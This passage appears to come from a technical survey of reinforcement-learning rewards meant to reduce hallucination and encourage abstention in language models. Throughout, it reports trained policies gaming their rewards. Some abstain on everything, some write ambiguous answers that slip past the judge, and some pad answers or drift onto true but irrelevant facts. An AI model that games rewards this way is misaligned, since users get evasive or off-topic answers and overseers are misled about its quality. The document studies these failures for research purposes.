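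GRPO also weakens the link between the penalty for false answers and the confidence threshold. With two completions per question, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages +1 and −1 whatever the size of the gap in reward. If one completion abstains and the other answers, the answer gets the +1 with probability $p$, so the break-even confidence is 50% even at $c=3$. RLOO keeps the size of the gap, and its threshold would be the intended 75%. In larger groups, the size of the penalty affects GRPO's advantages only if the group contains correct answers, false answers and abstentions together. Raising the penalty to get a very cautious policy may therefore have less effect under GRPO than the formula suggests.

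### Abstaining too often

Gao, Huang and colleagues found that rewarding abstention can make the policy stop answering questions it could get right. In their runs with the three-valued reward, abstention rose quickly at the start while accuracy fell, and with the smallest batch size the policy soon abstained on every question. Once all eight responses in a group are abstentions, every advantage is zero and learning stops, which they call the abstention trap.

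It arises because early in training many groups contain only false answers and abstentions. In such a group abstention always gets a positive advantage, so the policy can learn to abstain before it has learned to recall what it knows. Their remedy, KARL, makes the reward depend on what else is in the group:

| Group of eight responses | Correct | False | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
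| None is correct | does not occur | −1 | +1 |

A correct response shows that the policy can answer the question at least sometimes, so KARL's reward deducts a point for abstaining on it. In a group with one correct answer, three false ones and four abstentions, GRPO gives abstention an advantage of +0.38 under the three-valued reward, which encourages the policy to abstain on a question it has just answered correctly. Under KARL's reward, the advantage is −0.38. But in a group with four false answers and four abstentions, both rewards give false answers an advantage of −1 and abstentions +1, so KARL's reward by itself does not change the updates from the groups that cause the trap.

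This is why KARL has two training stages. In stage one, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, under which a group of false answers and abstentions has no effect. In stage two, all questions use KARL's reward, to turn the remaining false answers into abstentions. The results on NQ, where training used 19,200 questions:

| Training | Llama: correct / false / abstention | Qwen: correct / false / abstention |
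|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Correctness reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

The objection clearly holds for Qwen. The three-valued reward cut its correct answers by about half, so the policy was abstaining on many questions it could have answered. The caution also spread to other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% with the three-valued reward, but only to 62.5% with KARL. *TruthRL* reports no such collapse, and its Llama model answered 43.8% of NQ questions correctly, almost the same as before training. The two teams used different training questions, and training choices such as batch size evidently matter, since they changed how quickly the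 collapse happened.

KARL also produces more false answers than the three-valued reward. If a correct answer adds one point and a false answer subtracts one, KARL is ahead for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but behind for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). For Llama, the three-valued reward moves ahead once a false answer subtracts more than 1.5 points. Gao, Huang and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention, and KARL comes first in seven of eight comparisons (two models on four question sets). In the eighth, Qwen on a set of multiple-choice questions, the three-valued reward scores 91.1 and KARL 89.4. Whether a policy abstains too often depends on how much harm an error does, so a medical service and a trivia game could reasonably prefer different methods.

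KARL's test of knowledge is also crude. If the policy has a 10% chance of guessing right, a group of eight attempts includes a correct answer 57% of the time, and the abstentions in that group then lose a point. Smaller groups make the opposite error more common. A question the policy gets right 20% of the time looks unanswerable in 17% of groups of eight but 41% of groups of four. With groups of four, Llama's abstention rate on NQ rose from 40.6% to 56.8%, and correct answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%.

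Two further runs show how much the outcome depends on what the policy samples. Trained with only KARL's reward in both stages, Llama answered 36.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%. This is close to the result with the three-valued reward, as expected, since the two rewards give identical advantages in most groups. When stage one used only the correctness reward, Llama stopped abstaining and did not resume in stage two, because its samples no longer contained any abstentions to reinforce.

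When a language model judged whether responses were correct, false or abstentions, training also encouraged ambiguous responses that could pass as correct if they happened to contain the answer and as abstentions otherwise. Gao, Huang and colleagues therefore detected abstentions by matching fixed phrases and used the judge only for the remaining responses.

### Checking the facts in the reasoning

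None of these rewards looks at how the policy reached its answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, added a check on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into single facts and compares each with retrieved reference text. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{fact}}$$

The format term is 1 for the right format and −1 otherwise. The answer term is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a false answer. The last term is the share of facts that the references support. On the answer term alone, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above two thirds. If both are in the right format, a correct answer with entirely invented reasoning scores 3, the same as a refusal whose reasoning is fully supported.

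Ren and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with GRPO, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, one of them (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) went from 78.0% false answers to 57.7%, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Its share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. The additional refusals are useful, but there is no sign that the model learned any facts. SimpleQA also cannot reveal excessive caution in such a model, because refusing every question would lower its accuracy by less than two points.

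The fact check itself seems to have added little on this test. Ren and colleagues also trained the models with *TruthRL*'s three-valued reward, which reduced false answers to 61.0% for this model and 56.0% for the other, compared with 57.7% and 60.3% with KnowRL. With 300 test questions, these differences could be chance. KnowRL did better for both models on the Chinese version of the test, most clearly for the other model, where false answers fell to 52.3%, compared with 62.0% with TruthRL's reward.

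Li and Ng's method, FSPO, checks reasoning sentence by sentence. A sentence scores 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. It also flips the sign of the GRPO advantage for tokens in a contradicted sentence when the completion's advantage is positive, and for tokens in a supported sentence when it is negative. Training Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO raised its rate of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%. FSPO also did better on HaluEval than GRPO trained on the same data with only the answer reward.

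### Step-level faithfulness

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, applied a similar idea to small reasoning models that answer from a supplied text. They found that correct answers often follow from faulty reasoning. On a set of news questions, 67.4% of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were faithful to the text, but only 6% of its chains of thought had no unfaithful sentences. Training with GRPO on answers alone made answers more faithful over time but reasoning less faithful. Averaged over five question sets, however, the share of faithful answers rose from 66.2% to 77.3% for the distilled model but fell from 90.1% to 81.8% for Qwen3-1.7B.

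Their method, FaithRL, gives every reasoning token −1 if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, the tokens of each sentence get

$$R=R_{\text{fact}}-R_{\text{inf}}-R_{\text{rep}}$$

where $R_{\text{fact}}$ is 1 for a faithful sentence and −1 for an unfaithful one, and $R_{\text{rep}}$ penalises repeated strings of words. The middle term is a penalty on uninformative steps. It exists because a policy can collect rewards by restating safe facts from the text, much as Wu's policies copied passages. If a faithful sentence is nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one, it loses 0.2 for each time that the reasoning has returned to that sentence. The first restatement earns 0.8, the third 0.4 and the fifth nothing. (The penalty does not apply to unfaithful sentences.)

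When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before it and has the policy continue from there. If the original completion earns −1 and the new one +1, the shared beginning averages to 0, the faulty continuation gets −1 and the corrected one gets +1. This applies the leave-one-out idea from the middle of a text. Because both continuations start from the same words, it supplies the baseline that RLOO lacks for rewards within an answer.

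Nie and colleagues removed the parts one at a time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy here is an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer:

| Version | Faithful answers | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| without the penalty on uninformative steps | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| without the repetition penalty | 74.1% | 54.7 |
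| without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |

Resampling matters most, and the penalty on uninformative steps adds only about two points of faithfulness. FaithRL also cut the share of unfaithful sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers from 21.0% to 7.5%. The model that judged these sentences was not the one that supplied the reward, so it is less likely that the policy had merely learned to exploit the reward model's errors. FSPO, which the team ran as a baseline, gave only 69.5% faithful answers, fewer than plain GRPO, but was much more accurate.

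FaithRL addresses intrinsic hallucination but does not remove the incentive to guess. The final answer earns 1 if correct and −1 otherwise, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. A policy could learn from the step rewards to reason faithfully and still invent a conclusion when the text does not contain one.

### The KL penalty in these experiments

Nearly all of this training included a KL penalty, but the comparisons varied the reward or the data:

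| Method | Algorithm | KL penalty | What the comparison changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable problems | PPO | none in the stated objective | share of unanswerable problems |
| TruthRL | GRPO | yes | two-valued or three-valued reward |
| KARL | GRPO | β = 0.001 | reward and training stages |
| KnowRL | GRPO | yes, with an entropy bonus | whole method against others |
| FSPO | GRPO | β = 0.001 | sentence scores and token credit |
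| FaithRL | GRPO | yes | one component at a time |

These experiments isolate the effect of the reward fairly well, at least for TruthRL and KARL, but they do not directly measure what the KL penalty contributed. They do show the penalty's limits at the strength developers now use. In the KARL experiments, the untrained Qwen model served as the reference policy and abstained on 32.5% of NQ questions. With the same KL coefficient of 0.001, the correctness reward lowered that rate to 0% and the three-valued reward raised it to 83.0%.

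## Factuality rewards for long answers, 2025–2026

Most of the experiments with correctness rewards used questions with one short answer, which a program can mark as right, wrong or missing. A biography or an explanation is harder to mark because it may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, and the policy determines how many there are and what they are about. From August 2025 on, several teams trained policies with rewards for such answers. They had to prevent the policy from becoming more accurate just by making fewer claims or changing the subject.

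### Why precision is a poor target

The usual measure of a long answer's accuracy is precision, the share of its claims that evidence supports. VeriScore, an automatic tool, works like FActScore but counts only verifiable claims and searches the web for evidence. If it finds $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, the precision is $F/T$.

A policy can raise its expected precision by leaving out any claim less likely to be true than its average claim. Suppose it could make ten claims about a person, whose chances of being true fall in steps of five points from 95% to 50%. Its expected precision is 72.5% if it makes all ten, 85% if it makes the five safest, and 95% if it makes only the safest, so a one-sentence answer scores highest. The entailment reward for summaries had the same weakness.

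The policy can also replace uncertain claims with obvious ones, or with safe facts about another topic. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from early experiments. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and almost entirely true, but it hardly addressed the question. In the extreme case, a policy could score very well by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

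In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies learned to avoid errors by giving short, evasive answers. The researchers tried two remedies. The first scored each answer on its number of claims relative to the starting model's answer. The second used a language model to compare the policy's answer with the starting model's, with instructions to prefer the more informative one and ignore accuracy. They suspected that this judge still favoured the shorter answers, because the starting model's long ones contained so many hallucinations.

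### Terms for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, mainly at Meta, first published their method in August 2025 and revised the paper in July 2026. Their reward adds two terms to precision:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards the number of supported claims, with diminishing returns. The weight $\lambda$ is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in advantage estimation. The third term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from the starting model, and nothing otherwise. A completion in the wrong format gets −1.

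The relevance term and the KL penalty both compare the policy with a frozen model, but the relevance term compares the quality of answers rather than their probabilities. A policy can therefore change its wording completely without losing reward from the relevance term, as long as its answers remain better than the starting model's.

Training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 3,000 synthetic questions, this model wrote ten answers with a chain of thought, and SFT used the one with the highest precision. Reinforcement learning then used another 4,000 questions, with four completions each. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the team ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

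The algorithm was a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards or by the length of the completion, and it took only one gradient step per batch. It is therefore equivalent to RLOO except for a constant factor and a KL term in the loss.

The paper's most useful experiment varies the two weights. Two hypothetical answers to the Leon Wildes question illustrate their effect. A relevant answer makes 20 claims, 19 of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the starting model's answer. An off-topic answer makes 40 claims about immigration law, all supported, but the judge prefers the starting model's answer. The table gives the rewards for both at each setting, followed by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' measurements, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answer to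 the starting model's.

| λ | μ | Reward, relevant answer | Reward, off-topic answer | Measured precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.976 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.935 | 1.013 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.976 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
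| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.035 | 1.013 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.304 | 1.347 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The off-topic answer gets a higher reward in the same three settings where the trained policy's win rate fell below 50%. Adding the detail term without the relevance term gave the best precision but the worst win rate. The team read the answers from that run and found that the policy had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Even with both terms, a detail weight of 0.1 was enough to bring the problem back.

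Rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although one might have expected less detailed answers. The 1 added to the denominator may be the reason, because it gives a single true claim a score of 0.5, ten a score of 0.91 and fifty a score of 0.98. Topic drift was therefore a bigger problem than brevity in this experiment. The team's main model uses $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$, so its reward has no separate detail term.

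The loss contained a KL term, but it did not stop the drift in the runs without a relevance term. Controlling length was not enough either. The team trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers with different precision but about the same length. Its precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Online training on precision alone raised the win rate to 43.5%, and the relevance term added another 11 points.

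Language models made all of these measurements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute the lack of human checking to its cost, about $4 per answer. The training reward used Llama models to check claims and compare answers, while the evaluation used the original VeriScore and GPT-4o, so the policy did not simply learn the quirks of one checker. The win rate measures general helpfulness, so it detects topic drift only to the extent that drift makes an answer less helpful.

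### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) gives a completion 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The prompts were real user requests whose answers contain checkable facts. Before training, the team searched the web for each prompt, stored up to ten pages, and discarded prompts with fewer than three. During training, the program selected the eight stored passages that best matched the completion, and the language model Qwen3-32B read them together with the whole completion. This was two to four times as fast as checking claims one by one with VeriScore.

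The verifier is instructed not to count omissions, or claims the documents don't mention, as errors. An invented detail therefore passes if no retrieved page contradicts it. "I don't know" and answers with almost no content also pass.

If an answer makes $n$ claims and each independently has probability $q$ of not being contradicted, the expected reward is $q^n$. At $q=0.95$, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with thirty claims 21% of the time. Adding a claim can never raise this reward, so the policy gains nothing by padding an answer with safe facts, whereas padding can raise a precision reward. But the incentive to be brief is stronger than with precision. Since the reward does not favour informative answers, Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to preserve them. They describe their method as giving low scores to incorrect outputs and using the KL coefficient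 to retain the probability of correct answers.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two reasoning models that had already completed ordinary post-training. Comparison runs on the same models used SFT and DPO on answers chosen by VeriScore, VeriScore as a continuous reward, and a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward. In the results for Qwen3-8B, long-form hallucination is the share of claims that evidence does not support, averaged over biographies and questions about lesser-known subjects. Short-form hallucination is the share of wrong answers on two question sets, PopQA and GPQA. AlpacaEval is a length-corrected win rate on open-ended requests.

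| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

For Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR lowered long-form hallucination from 66.2% to 37.7% and short-form hallucination from 68.7% to 41.9%. VeriScore lowered these rates to 46.9% and 62.2%, respectively. With the quality rating as the reward, both models' long answers became less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

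The evaluation counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence failed to support it, even if nothing contradicted it, so the policy could not have improved its score merely by replacing false claims with uncheckable ones. On the biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in wrong or unsupported claims.

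### Abstention under the same reward

On short questions, Binary RAR uses the same reward as the earlier three-answer example, giving 1 for a correct answer or an abstention and 0 for a false answer. Answering therefore never earns more than abstaining, however confident the policy is. As in that example, only the KL penalty keeps the policy from replacing correct answers with abstentions.

The 8-billion-parameter policy still gave most of its correct answers after training, although it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The accuracy rates that Chen, Asai and colleagues report imply that wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71 to 27 per hundred questions and correct ones from about 20 to 18. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50 to 28 and correct ones from about 49 to 44. When the instructions required an answer, the policy was as accurate as before training, so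 it had not lost the knowledge.

### Why the continuous reward lowered quality

The formula for the optimal policy may explain why VeriScore damaged general quality so much more than Binary RAR did. With $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of only 0.01 multiplies the odds of one completion over another by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A continuous reward contains many such differences, and some reflect style or verification errors rather than truth. Binary RAR gives the same reward to every completion that passes, so in theory the reference policy's preferences among them remain.

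The paper's tests of other rewards partly support this explanation. When the verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10 instead of 0 or 1, the policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. When the reward was the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements. But turning VeriScore into a 0-or-1 reward, with a threshold of 0.5, also lowered quality. This threshold lets an answer pass with half of its claims unsupported, so the policy can still gain by adding safe claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the reward must be binary and based on the response as a whole.

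The comparison with VeriScore does not show that Binary RAR is better than the full reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The team took the VeriScore reward from that work, but the team's description of the baseline mentions no terms for detail or relevance. The baseline's fall on AlpacaEval therefore resembles the 43.5% win rate that precision alone produced at Meta.

The other weakness is that the team stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general test. The paper uses the same tests to show that the models kept their abilities, so part of that result comes from the choice of checkpoint. However, early stopping did not fully equalise the methods. The VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval despite training for half as many steps.

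### The KL test

Chen, Asai and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient while keeping Binary RAR as the reward. At $\beta=0.001$, the policy wrote overly short answers, which reduced hallucination only because they contained little information, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. At $\beta=0.003$, the answers stayed informative, and the policy kept both its improvement in factuality and its general abilities.

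The paper does not name the model used in this test. It was probably Qwen3-4B, because that model's main run used $\beta=0.003$, while Qwen3-8B's main run used 0.001 and scored 53.9 on AlpacaEval, only slightly lower than before training. If so, a coefficient of 0.001 preserved informative answers in the larger model but was too weak for the smaller one, and no single value of $\beta$ is safe in general.

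This is much more direct evidence about the KL penalty than most factuality experiments provide, because the reward stayed the same. The stronger penalty preserved the length and usefulness of the reference policy's answers while the reward removed false claims, but it did not make the policy more truthful by itself. On XSum, by contrast, a stronger penalty preserved the reference policy's unsupported details. Qwen3 also made many false claims, but its answers were informative, and training on the reward could have made them less so.

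The optimal policy cannot explain why the two coefficients gave such different results, because it is practically the same for both. It multiplies the probability of a passing completion, relative to a failing one, by $e^{1000}$ at $\beta=0.001$ and by $e^{333}$ at $\beta=0.003$. Both factors are so large that the optimal policy is practically the reference policy with all failing completions removed. Suppose the reference policy writes a detailed answer 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, and 20% of the detailed answers pass but 95% of the short ones do. The optimal policy then writes short answers about 35% of the time at either coefficient.

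The difference must therefore have arisen during training, before the policy reached any optimum. (GRPO's version of the penalty has a slightly different optimum, but at such small coefficients that optimum would also hardly differ between the two settings.) A likely mechanism is that brevity helps on nearly every prompt, so writing less is easier to learn than which particular claims are false. A stronger penalty opposes the shift toward shorter answers at each update and gives the policy time to learn which claims to avoid. The paper does not test this explanation.

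### Replacing the KL penalty with a quality reward

A KL penalty can preserve useful answers only if the reference policy produces them. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with no SFT stage, and they consider the standard penalty inapplicable in that setting. A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions in the required format, so penalizing divergence from it would discourage much of what training is meant to teach.

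They instead used a reward for general quality from a small reward model trained on human preferences. The objective printed in the paper contains a KL term, but the training settings switch it off.

The rest of the reward, called dual-fact alignment, rewards the policy for stating the facts the pretrained model has learned and no others. Before training, the pretrained model answers each question eight times. Other models extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. Removing duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims leaves a checklist of about 11 facts. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness model, which estimates, without looking anything up, how likely a claim is to be true.

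During training, a verifier marks each checklist item as stated correctly, contradicted or missing. Recall is the share of all items that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the share stated correctly among those that the answer addresses. The truthfulness score is the average estimate over all claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist. The best version used

$$R=\tfrac14R_{\text{recall}}+\tfrac14R_{\text{precision}}+\tfrac12R_{\text{truth}}+0.1R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{length}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

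The length term is zero for answers up to 850 tokens and then falls in a straight line to −1 at 2,048 tokens.

Suppose one answer states six of eleven checklist items correctly, contradicts one and omits four, and has a truthfulness score of 0.85. A one-sentence answer states one item correctly and scores 0.95 for truthfulness. The first three terms add up to 0.776 for the fuller answer and 0.748 for the short one. If truthfulness were the only factual term, the short answer would score higher. The checklist also discourages topic drift, because its items come from answers to the question and facts about another subject do not count towards recall.

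Li and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with different weights. The table shows recall and precision on LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, where full recall requires 32 supported facts. For the win rates, a language model compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's on two other sets of questions.

| Weights: recall, precision, truthfulness | Recall | Precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
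|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with ten examples in the prompt | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

With the truthfulness term but not the recall term, precision was highest, but recall fell by almost half and the answers usually lost the comparison. These runs also included the general-quality reward, but its weight of 0.1 was too low to keep the answers informative, so it was mostly the recall term that did this. Without the truthfulness term, precision was slightly lower than before training, because the policy covered more facts and made more errors in doing so.

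Li and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already learned to answer questions. For this model, they replaced the general-quality reward with a KL penalty. Its FActScore rose from 61.1% to 65.0%, and its recall on LongFact rose from 0.412 to 0.686 with slightly better precision. Large improvements thus occurred both with the quality reward and with the KL penalty. The paper does not compare the two on the same starting model or include a run without either, so it does not show how much each contributed.

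After some 20 hours of preparation, computing rewards with the checklist took about 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. However, the policy cannot learn facts that the pretrained model never states. The truthfulness model was 83% accurate on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, so the policy can also still earn a high score for some false claims.

### A penalty that grows with task success

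*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on the medical language model of that name, describes two familiar failures. The model's main reward is a score from 0 to 1 based on a list of criteria, such as covering the warning signs of a disease. As its predecessor approached the limit on common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details for small gains in score, which increased the risk of hallucination. But when the developers subtracted the share of false claims from the reward, a policy could respond by adding true statements of little value or by writing short, cautious answers.

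To limit padding, the developers merge claims that mean nearly the same thing and weight each remaining claim by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer. This stops a policy from gaining reward by repeating a safe fact in different words. It may not stop padding with new facts, because an irrelevant fact that fills its own sentence still gets a high weight. Relevance to the patient's question has to come from the task criteria. The developers added to these criteria during training as they found answers that scored well despite hidden flaws.

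To prevent excessive caution, they made the penalty depend on the task score $R_{\text{task}}$:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}}-0.85}{0.2}\right)h$$

where $h$ is the weighted share of claims that the verifier refuted or could not confirm. The factor in front of $h$ is close to 0 for task scores below 0.75 and close to 1 above 0.95. An answer that does the task badly therefore loses almost nothing for its errors, while a very good answer pays the full penalty. The developers wanted the policy to learn medical reasoning before the penalty could discourage it from attempting difficult answers.

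The rise in the penalty is steep enough to have a side effect:

| Task score | Share of penalty applied | Total reward if 5% of claims are faulty | Total reward if 20% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 8% | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.825 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 0.854 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.900 | 0.751 |

When 5% of claims are faulty, a better task score always raises the total reward. When 20% are faulty, raising the task score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total reward, so the policy gets a higher reward by doing the task less well. This can happen whenever more than 8% of claims are faulty. The model's error rates were mostly at or below that level, so the problem may not have arisen for that model, but the same settings could fail with a less accurate one.

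The Baichuan-M3 team compared three rewards from the same intermediate checkpoint. With the task reward alone, the score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, reached about 0.68, while the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. A fixed penalty reduced hallucination but severely lowered the HealthBench score. The gated penalty brought hallucination down to about 3.5% and kept the score at about 0.665. The final model had 2.45% of its claims refuted, compared with 4.68% for a version without the factuality reward, but scored 1.1 points lower on HealthBench (65.1 instead of 66.2).

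The developer made these measurements itself, using a more careful version of the checking system that supplied the reward. The team also tested whether the model's false claims matched what it appeared to believe when questioned separately. The share that matched rose to 44.9% after training on the factuality reward, which suggests that training had mainly removed errors the model could avoid. The policy appears to have become more selective about what it stated rather than learning new facts, as with Binary RAR's effect on short questions.

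### The safeguards side by side

The four methods prevented short and irrelevant answers in quite different ways:

| Method | Against saying too little | Against irrelevant or padded text | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | comparison with the starting model's answer; optional detail term | the same comparison | yes, in the loss |
| Binary RAR | KL penalty and early stopping | no reward for extra claims; KL penalty and early stopping | β = 0.001 (8B) or 0.003 (4B) |
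| Dual-fact alignment, from a pretrained model | checklist recall | checklist, length penalty and general-quality reward | none |
| Dual-fact alignment, from an instruct model | checklist recall | checklist, length penalty and KL penalty | yes |
| Baichuan-M3 | task criteria; weaker factuality penalty on poor answers | task criteria; merging of repeated claims | none in the stated reward |

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found that policies trained only to cover the points on a list of criteria gave more complete answers, but also longer ones with more unnecessary and false content. On medical questions from HealthBench, these answers beat the untrained model's only 22.1% of the time. Their FORK reward keeps the credit for coverage but also requires each part of an answer to be necessary and factually correct. This raised the win rate to 74.1% and produced shorter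 answers that covered about as many of the points. The necessity requirement directly discourages topic drift. For example, a true statement about immigration law would earn nothing in an answer about Leon Wildes if the question did not call for it.
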